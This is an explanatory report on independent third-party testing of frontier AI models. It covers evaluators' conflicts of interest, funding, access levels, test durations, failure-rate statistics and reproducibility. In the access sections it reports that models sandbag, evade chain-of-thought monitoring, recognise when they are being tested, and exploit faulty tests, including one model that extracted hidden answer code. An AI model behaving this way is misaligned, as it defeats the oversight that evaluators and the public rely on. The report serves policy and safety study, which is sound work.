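The US system for certifying aircraft gives the regulator much more power, but it has still had trouble with who chooses and pays the checkers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do the work on its behalf. The agency used to appoint these employees individually. From 2009 Boeing selected and managed them, and it also paid their salaries.

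Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

In September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that the arrangement created conflicts of interest that had put passengers at risk. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the employees in this role who responded reported potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

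An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to independently judge Boeing's work on it. In the terms of the inequality, the Boeing employees had careers to lose, and the FAA lacked the information to catch their omissions. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer picks for this work.

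This comparison fits a developer's own safety staff better than an outside tester, since the people doing the checks were Boeing employees. The crashes also show only that delegation can fail badly, not how often it does. US airlines built up a very good safety record while the FAA was delegating work to manufacturers.

Aviation also has advantages that AI lacks. The FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft, it had detailed technical standards, and investigators can usually work out why an aeroplane crashed. If a tester wrongly clears an AI model that later helps someone commit a crime, nobody may ever trace the harm back to the test. The chance of exposure, q, could therefore be lower for AI testers than it was for Boeing's staff.

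### What independence now requires

The AI industry has begun to write its own rules for outside testers. The most detailed is AEF-1, a 2025 standard by Conrad Stosz and colleagues that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, promotes it.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main requirements of AEF-1. An evaluator must be able to put its own questions to the model and should ideally see the model's internal workings. It needs enough computing power to explore and repeat its tests, and enough time to do them thoroughly. It must also control the evaluation's scope, its methods and how the results are presented. Kalkar and colleagues report that, under AEF-1, people should stand aside from an evaluation if they or an immediate family member directly own shares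 in the company.

On 18 September 2026 the Forum published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter is about evaluators who work inside companies, but its five conditions would make sense for most outside testers:

- **Independence.** Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it. The evaluator must have full editorial control, disclose its conflicts of interest and refuse any payment that depends on its findings.
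- **Different viewpoints.** A company should use several evaluators with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies should be able to remove information only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue if their findings embarrass the company.
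- **Access.** Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Some of the signatories work for evaluators such as METR, SecureBio and Transluce, which could gain work if companies followed the letter. They signed in a personal capacity, and the conditions would also limit evaluators, but the letter calls for people to disclose this kind of interest.

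Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AEF-1 standard still has large gaps, including an employment check that misses recent jobs, past consulting and open job offers. The standard does not expressly stop a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator, and it allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman also thinks it is too lenient about friends, relatives and colleagues.

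The gap for job offers may matter more than the rule on shares. Suppose a Brightwater employee earns $200,000 a year and owns $200,000 of Larkfield's shares. If a bad test result lowered the share price by 5%, the employee would lose $10,000. But if Larkfield was offering them a job at four times their salary, a bad result could cost them $600,000 a year. The rule on shares is still worth having, because a former Larkfield employee might own many times more shares, but it covers only some of the financial pressure on a tester.

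To address part of this problem, Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. They also propose standard contract terms, so that a company cannot look for an auditor who will accept weaker ones.

### METR's donors and friends

METR comes closer to these standards than most evaluators. Its income comes mainly from donations, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier companies or at their direction. It promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest that it cannot remove. In August 2026, METR announced on its *Updates* page that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could survive a dispute with any one developer.

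AI companies give METR a significant amount of free use of their models, which it needs for its evaluations, research and engineering. They also decide whether it gets the deeper access that some of its work requires. METR therefore has something to lose from an unfavorable report even though it charges no fee, so V in the inequality has to include access as well as money. Adan and colleagues treat a charitable grant as a resource that the evaluator controls for as long as the funding lasts, but they count free credits from an AI company as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the company can withdraw them.

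There is some evidence that METR can criticise a company and still be welcome there. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new weaknesses. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access. This is reassuring, but a company may be glad to learn of a weakness it can fix, and might be less friendly to an evaluator that told it to cancel a release.

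METR's social ties are harder to deal with than its funding. It acknowledges that some staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. METR could satisfy Anthropic's rule against close personal relationships by keeping staff who have them off its work on Anthropic, but an outsider cannot easily check whether it does.

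### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture, a consulting firm, has a more obvious conflict because Anthropic is paying it to place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better.

The two companies also do other business together. *The awkward honesty of Anthropic paying its own evaluator*, a pseudonymous commentary (claudenews, 2026), describes Accenture as a customer for Anthropic's coding tool and a partner that helps other businesses adopt its models. If that business is significant, the arrangement fails the Forum's condition on independence. Kalkar and colleagues would also object. They want a rule to stop AI evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, and they cite as a model the US law that bars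 financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

Accenture's size helps because the company does not depend on Anthropic for its survival, as a small testing firm might. L in the inequality is also large, since a scandal over a false report could lose Accenture clients in many other industries. But V is large as well if an unfavorable report could endanger a profitable partnership, and nobody outside the two companies knows whether L or V is larger.

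Anthropic's rule against evaluators owning its shares does little about a partnership like this one, because Accenture can profit from Anthropic's success without owning shares.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and is in early discussions with several other organisations. Using more than one evaluator should help, because a weak report is easier to notice beside a strong one. This only works if the evaluators examine some of the same questions, and Anthropic still chooses all the evaluators.

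### Is METR independent enough?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. He compared the idea to bank regulation, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) responded that METR could not play that role because it is not independent, has too few staff, and could lose any authority it has if Anthropic chose to take it away.

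Gyges praises METR for being open about its social ties but thinks METR understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges argues that if the same rules applied to METR, it would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

The usual reply is that very few people can evaluate frontier models. Many of them learned how at AI companies or alongside people who now work there, so excluding everyone with a connection would leave almost nobody to do the work. People who make this reply would prefer critics to point to particular bad decisions instead of assuming that friendships have influenced the evaluators.

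This is a good argument against a complete ban, but it does not rule out narrower ones. If 100 people in the world could do this work, and 60 of them had a close tie to one of four big developers, 15 to each, a rule that excluded all 60 would leave only 40 evaluators. If people had to avoid only the company they had a tie to, 85 would be available for any one developer. Some of the 85 would have friends at a competitor, which is also a conflict, but probably a smaller one.

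The Gujarat experiment also gives some support to the reply. The same audit firms became more honest when the researchers changed how the firms were chosen, paid and checked, so reforming these arrangements may be more useful than searching for people with no connections. But those auditors had business relationships with the plants, and the researchers did not test whether random assignment and back-checks would make people more willing to embarrass their friends.

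Gyges's other two complaints are about METR's size and its lack of authority. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, which is very few for watching several of the world's largest AI developers, but its new money should allow it to hire more. Money cannot give it authority, however. Anthropic can end METR's access, and could do the same to an evaluator with no friends at the company, whereas a bank cannot tell a government supervisor to leave. Only a law or a binding contract could stop Anthropic from ending an evaluator's access.

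*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, whose author works with the campaign group ControlAI, agrees that evaluators are not independent, but makes the broader argument that their work moves the burden of proof away from AI companies. On this view, the public starts to expect evaluators to show that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe. A release gate that required positive evidence of safety would largely meet this objection, whoever did the testing.

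### Four ways to pay

Outside testing needs skilled people and can take weeks, so someone has to pay for it. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly and that their field should model itself on larger, established industries. The money could come from four sources.

| Source of money | Main advantage | Who could use the money to apply pressure |
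|---|---|---|
| The developer's fee | Quick to arrange | The developer |
| Philanthropy | No payment from the developer | Donors, including any who invest in AI |
| A levy on all developers | Developers pay, but none controls a tester's fee | The body that runs the fund |
| A public budget | Developers cannot withdraw the money | The government of the day |

A fee from the developer is the easiest funding to arrange, and a good contract can reduce the risk. If Larkfield paid Brightwater for three years in advance, Larkfield could not punish an unfavorable report by withholding the money. Duflo and colleagues note that New York's attorney general reached a similar agreement with credit rating agencies in 2008, which required up-front payment for ratings. Brightwater would face pressure again when the contract came up for renewal, because Larkfield could then choose another tester.

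An evaluator funded by donations does not need fees from the developer, but donors have interests too. A donor with shares in AI companies might prefer a reassuring report, while one who gives because they fear AI might prefer an alarming one. The evaluator can reduce both kinds of pressure by having many donors and publishing their names. METR names many of its supporters, though the list does not show which of them invest in AI.

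Kalkar and colleagues prefer a levy, on the principle that companies should pay for checks on the risks they create but should not choose the checker. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed fund would collect fees from developers and select, assign and pay the evaluators. Neither developers nor evaluators would have any role in running the fund. Some of the money would be reserved for replication and retesting, much like Gujarat's back-checks, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto this work.

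Levies already exist in other industries, but few go this far. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees that fund the government's review of their clinical trials. US public companies pay a levy for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises financial auditors, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party directly hired the auditor. Their experiment is only partial evidence for a levy, because they raised the money for the central pool themselves instead of collecting it from the plants.

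A levy would also concentrate power. An evaluator that could get work only through the fund might try to please its managers, who might themselves come under pressure from industry or politicians. Kalkar and colleagues suggest yearly independent audits of the fund and a publicly accountable body to approve its budget and fees. In the United States, the levy would also require a new law to make developers pay.

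When testing is publicly funded, no developer can cut off the money, but a new government can. Public salary limits also make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff, and governments may want their own country's AI companies to succeed. Some organisations reduce these risks by combining funding sources. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and keeps the committees that review its research independent of both.

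Regulators can also stop companies from choosing the testers they pay, without setting up a fund. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer itself, while the firm pays. A similar power over AI developers would let a government choose the tester without paying for the test.

Developers could pool their money before any law required it. Meta did something similar on its own for its Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove content. It set up a trust that it cannot revoke, with an initial $130 million over six years, and the trust holds the contracts with board members, so Meta cannot dismiss them directly. But the board still relies on Meta to add money periodically. A trust for AI testing would need enough money at the start to keep its evaluators working for years after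 a finding the developers disliked.

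## How much access and time outside testers get

Suppose Larkfield hires Brightwater on ideal terms, paying three years of fees in advance and doing no other business with the firm. Brightwater's staff still cannot report a danger they had no means of finding. If they can test Heron only as a finished product and for just five days, they will learn much less about it than Larkfield's own scientists know.

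### Six kinds of access

The shallowest kind of access is the public interface, which is either the product that customers use or an API, through which a program can send the model thousands of questions. It lets Brightwater see what an ordinary user could get from Heron. But if Heron refuses a question, Brightwater cannot tell whether the model could have answered it. For example, Anthropic released one model in two forms in 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Someone with an ordinary Fable account therefore cannot measure how dangerous the underlying model is in those two fields. Public access also comes too late to influence the release.

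A version with its safeguards removed lets testers measure what the model could do if those safeguards failed. Developers usually back up refusal training with classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. Testers learn most when they can turn off each layer separately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether OpenAI's newest flagship model would help someone evade the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Every version with full safeguards refused every request. With the biology classifiers off, the first version SecureBio received refused only 2.1% of requests, although earlier models had refused all of them at the same stage. Testers who had only the finished product would not have known that nearly all the refusals depended on the classifiers. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every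 request even without the classifiers.

SecureBio also had access to a "railfree" version without either layer of biological safeguards, which scored 69.8% on the same test. Better elicitation might have raised this score, as with any such score.

Many models write out their reasoning (a "chain of thought") before they answer. By reading the raw text, testers can often tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, was refusing, or was sandbagging, but they cannot see reasoning the model doesn't write down. Access to this text is less useful than it was a year ago. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that the next version was even better at evading this kind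 of monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples that the tester chooses. Testers can use it to check whether someone with modest resources could remove the model's refusals or bring out an ability that prompting does not. This is especially important if customers will be able to fine-tune the model. If Brightwater trained Heron on 500 laboratory problems and its score stayed at 73%, that would be better evidence of a real limit than the same score from prompting alone, but not proof, since other examples or longer training might raise the score.

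The deepest technical access lets testers examine a model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the values the model computes as it works on a question. Testers can look for internal patterns associated with lying, or change the computed values directly and see whether harmful behaviour appears. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such methods found harmful behaviour that question-and-answer testing had missed entirely. That research used models whose weights anyone can download. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed model.

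Even with complete access to Heron's weights, Brightwater could not tell whether Larkfield had a second, more dangerous model, or whether its managers had ignored a warning. To find out, testers need documents and conversations with staff. But a company can write an inaccurate document, and testers may have no logs to check it against.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the final model, a railfree version, the raw reasoning and written answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these, but worried that later models might misbehave less visibly because they had learned to evade the monitoring. It concluded that a traditional pre-release test could not rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

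### Three access levels and four assurance levels

A system card may mention "external testing" without saying which of these kinds of access the testers had. In January 2026, two groups proposed scales that would make such statements more precise.

Charnock and colleagues' scale describes the access testers get when they evaluate dangerous capabilities. At Access Level 1 (AL1), testers can query the model, several of its checkpoints and a version without refusal training. They can also read the raw reasoning, switch the classifiers on and off, and see basic information about the training data and safeguards. Charnock and colleagues expect this level of access to reveal only obvious weaknesses, and suggest it for minor updates and low-risk models.

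AL2 adds fine-tuning, a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests, and log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word. Testers can then estimate the model's maximum capabilities more confidently, but they still see only part of its internal workings. At AL3 they see all of those workings, along with the developer's full test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. This should give the most accurate results, but it is largely untried. Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide AL2 now. They match the three levels to the EU code of practice's standards for "appropriate" access, but acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation.

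More of one kind of access does not always make up for less of another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find by asking the model questions, even with the whole training dataset. Similarly, a tester with only three days can make little use of a thousand pages of documents.

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how far a reader can trust an auditor's conclusion about a company and its models. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimated the costs in the table.

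| Level | Typical length and access | What auditors can establish | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; API access to several versions, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
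| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some internals, decision records, interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results; whether the company followed its release gate | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full internals, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
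| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, as far as the verification tools can detect it | New methods of evasion; compromised chips; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, Brightwater could say that in three weeks it found no evidence that Heron can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It would take Larkfield's word for most other things. At AAL-2, it would repeat some of Larkfield's tests and confirm that customers were getting the same model it had examined, but it would still assume that Larkfield was not actively deceiving it.

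At AAL-3, auditors no longer assume this and can catch most concealment, but they still have to assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 to withstand even a determined, well-funded effort to cheat, for purposes such as checking whether the United States and China were both keeping an AI safety agreement. They guessed that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon.

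The shortage of qualified auditors and the risk of delaying a launch are probably bigger obstacles than money to developers going further. Even $5 million a year is less than 0.02% of the $30 billion that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise in September 2026.

### How long testers have had

Developers often do not disclose how long outsiders had to test a model. The fullest public list is in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who used an AI model to help collect quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports and checked some of them by hand. The table shows a selection from that list, along with SecureBio's dates for GPT-6.2 Astra.

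| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days from first access to final report |

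These windows have not grown steadily longer, although the undisclosed ones could be longer or shorter. Both the EU's code of practice and the AEF-1 standard for evaluators mention 20 business days as a suitable minimum for many evaluations. Of the tests in the table, only METR's work on GPT-5 could have met that minimum. METR first received the model four weeks before release, but miclchen could not establish whether METR kept access until then.

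Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the release, and a second on 26 January. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop. Some testers get no time before a release. In September 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of British pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

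When testers report their findings can matter as much as how long they have to test. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its first findings on 30 October. It got updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, and the model went on sale on 17 November. OpenAI had time to strengthen the refusals because SecureBio warned it within four days of getting the model. If SecureBio had saved everything for the final report, OpenAI would have had four days, including a weekend, to make the change and have it tested again.

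Longer tests also have a drawback, because a checkpoint from a month before launch may differ noticeably from the model customers get. A developer could reduce this problem by giving outside testers an early checkpoint to prepare on and then a few more days with the final version.

Outsiders also have far less computing power. OpenAI reported using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip, to search automatically for ways past the safeguards of its GPT-5.6 models. To match that in eight days, an outside team would need about 3,600 of these chips running day and night.

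### What 300 clean attempts prove

A short test also allows fewer attempts, and a small number of attempts can rule out only a high rate of failure. Suppose Brightwater tries 300 times to get a dangerous answer out of Heron and fails every time. Let p be the chance that the safeguards fail on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them come back clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

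To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%, which corresponds to 95% confidence. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so np must be about −ln(0.05), which is very nearly 3. The highest plausible failure rate is therefore

p ≈ 3/n

For Brightwater's 300 attempts, that is 3/300, or 1%. If people made a million similar attempts on Heron, a 1% failure rate would produce 10,000 dangerous answers.

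| Clean attempts | Failure rate they cannot rule out | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate could be far below these limits, or even zero. But if it were 0.1%, Brightwater would still have a 74% chance of seeing no failures in 300 attempts.

If each careful attempt takes an hour and Brightwater has four people working eight hours a day, they could make 96 attempts in three working days and rule out failure rates above about 3%. In 20 days they could make 640 and rule out rates above about 0.5%. Automated attempts are much faster, though they may be less inventive than a skilled attacker's.

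The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The attempts are independent.** If Brightwater made its 300 attempts by rewording 30 requests ten times each, and the rewordings nearly always succeeded or failed together, it would have little more evidence than 30 attempts provide. The limit would then be closer to 10%.
- **The attempts resemble real use.** Brightwater may not think of the requests that real users will make. An attacker who finds one wording that works can also repeat it and share it, so the failure rate on typical requests says little about a determined attacker.
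- **The model and its safeguards stay the same.** A result for the checkpoint of 3 March may not hold for the version that Larkfield sells.
- **Heron behaves as it would outside the test.** A model that recognises a test may be more careful during it.
- **Testers recognise every failure.** A subtly dangerous answer may look harmless to someone without the right expertise.

Deeper access can reduce the number of attempts testers need. If Heron had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting its answer with "Yes", a tester who could only read its answers would need thousands of attempts to measure that chance. A tester who could see log-probabilities could read it off after one question, but would still have to check whether the rest of the answer was dangerous.

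### Why weak access makes models look less capable

When testers want to know the most a model can do, they try several methods and report the best score. If S is the set of methods that their access allows, and M is the set of all methods that someone might use, then

best score from S ≤ best score from M

because every method in S is also in M. Deeper access adds methods, and an extra method can raise the best score but never lower it. Better elicitation raised Heron's score from 58% to 73%, and suppose that fine-tuning would raise it again to 79%. Testers with only the public interface would report 58%, even if they did everything right. Repeating the test with the same access would not correct this error.

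Other errors can push a score up. A model may score well by chance on a small test, have been trained on the answers, or cheat. When METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (the length of tasks, in human working time, that it completes half the time), the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

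The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these cases. Counting them as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

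More time would help with this kind of error, because testers could repair the faulty tasks and rerun them. They still could not correct the downward bias without the right access.

### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without paying and without its safeguards. In 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses this case to illustrate accidental exposure, one of seven security risks identified through workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists. The others include stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after a test ends.

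Google supported that work, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of their real examples come from ordinary business software or criminal use of AI and involve no outside evaluator. They do show that shallow access carries some risk, because a competitor who can only ask a model questions can still train a copycat on large numbers of its answers.

Trade secrets are a separate concern. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. An evaluator who works with several developers might also accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

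A malicious evaluator could use a model without guardrails to help plan an attack, and criminals could use a list of wordings that defeat a safeguard. The model can also cause trouble during a test. eWeek reports that Anthropic paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations in 2026 after an incident, and that the company said the model's behaviour and failures in security controls had both contributed to it.

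These are good reasons for care, but they do not justify every limit. Testers can use a model without guardrails through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers, so fear of losing the weights is a poor reason to refuse access. Release schedules seem to explain the very short tests better than security concerns do. A dishonest evaluator could do a lot of damage even in five days, while longer tests take up supervising staff's time and can delay a launch.

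### Secure access and its costs

Several arrangements let testers see more while limiting what they could steal or leak. The simplest is for the developer to run the model on its own computers and provide an API for deeper functions, such as fine-tuning the model or viewing its internal values. These functions take work to build and maintain, and testers can use only the ones the developer has built. OpenAI by default gives assessors models that are meant to be public or ready for release, and provides more sensitive access under strict security controls when a test requires it.

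Ordinary security measures deal with many of the remaining risks. Larkfield could give each tester a temporary account that expires automatically, restrict it to what that person needs, and log everything they do. These measures are cheap compared with building a frontier model, but they take up time from security staff, who may never have worked with outside evaluators. A standard contract and one employee assigned to answer testers' questions would reduce the burden.

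For the most sensitive documents, Larkfield could borrow a method from company mergers, in which each side needs to examine the other's secrets before the deal is certain. A small "clean team" reads the documents in a controlled room or on monitored computers, and stays out of any decision where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Larkfield could also divide the material among several auditors so that no one auditor could leak all of it. Both methods slow the work. Dividing the material also makes it harder to notice problems that show up only when two documents are read together, so a lead auditor would have to combine the findings.

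Testers also have confidential information. If Larkfield records everything Brightwater's staff do, it will have their private test questions and could train its next model to answer them well. OpenAI says it has agreed not to retain data from some outside tests where this was needed. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent developers from watching or influencing the tests at all, but this would also make it harder for developers to catch a tester who is misusing the model.

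Secure enclaves might resolve this conflict. An enclave is a sealed area of a computer chip that can run a test without showing the model to the tester or the questions to the developer. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this on Nvidia's H100 chips with OpenMined's software framework, PySyft, but so far only with small systems that no customer relies on. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved has to be online at the same time, and that such privacy tools probably need to become more efficient before testers can rely on them for large models.

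## What it takes to reproduce a safety result

Heron scored 73% on the laboratory questions, which was above Larkfield's warning line. Suppose Larkfield follows up with 100 long planning tasks that are closer to real laboratory work. Heron completes 12, fewer than the 15 that Larkfield had decided beforehand would be cause for concern, so the system card states that Heron gives "no serious uplift above threshold". Uplift is how much more people can do with a model than without it, for example with only a search engine.

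Brightwater wants to run the test again. It already has access to Heron, but it also needs to know exactly what Larkfield did.

### The materials for a rerun

| What Brightwater needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The exact checkpoint | Brightwater may test a later version of Heron, and could not tell whether a different score came from the extra training |
| The prompts | Brightwater has to write its own tasks, which may be easier or harder |
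| The tools and scaffolding | Heron may fail tasks that it could do with better software, and Brightwater would wrongly confirm the claim |
| The elicitation budget | Nobody can tell whether 12 is the most Heron can do or just where Larkfield stopped |
| The scoring rules | Larkfield may fail a plan with one missing step while Brightwater passes it |
| The raw outputs | Brightwater cannot find grading mistakes, or separate the tasks Heron refused from those it could not do |
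| The threshold and its rationale | Brightwater can confirm the 12, but not that 12 means "no serious uplift" |

Scaffolding, or a harness, is the software that lets a model work through a task, for example by giving it tools, saving its notes and retrying failed steps. The budget covers attempts, time and tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). The list is long because a test never measures a model alone. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a test also measures the prompt format, the settings and the surrounding software.

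When developers report that outside red-teamers found no uplift above a threshold, they almost never publish the test protocol or the reason for the threshold. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a proposal for a leading machine-learning conference. Without the reason for the threshold, Brightwater could count 12 completed tasks again and still learn little about uplift. Heron would add almost nothing if novices with a search engine could complete 11 of the tasks, but it might make a big difference if they could complete only 2.

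*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what a developer is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. Even a perfect rerun can't answer the last question, because it checks only the test.

### Running the same test or a different one

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes between confirming a developer's result and testing its robustness. To confirm a result, outsiders check the developer's own work, for instance by running the same prompts again with the same scoring, which the Forum confusingly calls "replication testing". To test robustness, they use a different method and see whether the safety claim still holds.

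A rerun is a good way to find errors in how a test was carried out. If Larkfield's scoring program wrongly failed every plan over a certain length, Brightwater could discover this by grading the same outputs itself. But if the 100 tasks were a poor measure of the ability to make a weapon, the rerun would give the same misleading result of 12.

Brightwater could look for that problem with a different method, such as watching novices use Heron for harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty. But if the results contradicted Larkfield's, nobody would know which of the many differences between the two studies caused the disagreement. It therefore makes sense to rerun the original test first, where possible, and then change one thing at a time.

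According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders usually rerun only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Heron's 12 against a threshold of 15 would qualify. The Forum reports that reruns often reveal subtle problems, such as a programming error, a biased scoring method or a model that reacts strongly to small changes in wording. It also warns that reruns are expensive, that outsiders often struggle to get a nearly identical version of the model, and that models do not give the same answer every time. These limits are real, though the Forum's members have an interest in stressing them because outsiders would be checking their results.

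### Twelve successes or twenty-one

Suppose Larkfield gives Brightwater everything in the table, and Brightwater finds that Heron completes 21 of 100 tasks. That is above the line of 15, while Larkfield's result was below it. The difference could be due to chance, or one of them may have made a mistake.

The gap is 9 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by luck if both teams repeated their tests many times, is

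√(0.12 × 0.88 / 100 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 100) ≈ 0.052

or 5.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

9 ± 1.96 × 5.2 ≈ −1 to 19 points

Because this range includes zero, neither result refutes the other. It also includes gaps as large as 19 points, so Brightwater has not confirmed Larkfield's result either. Neither result shows whether the true rate is above the 15% threshold, because Larkfield's 12 successes are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 20%, and Brightwater's 21 with one of about 14% to 30%.

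More tasks would help. To have 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap of this size, each team would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.21 × 0.79) / 0.09² ≈ 260 tasks

where 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 100 tasks each, they would detect such a gap only about 40% of the time.

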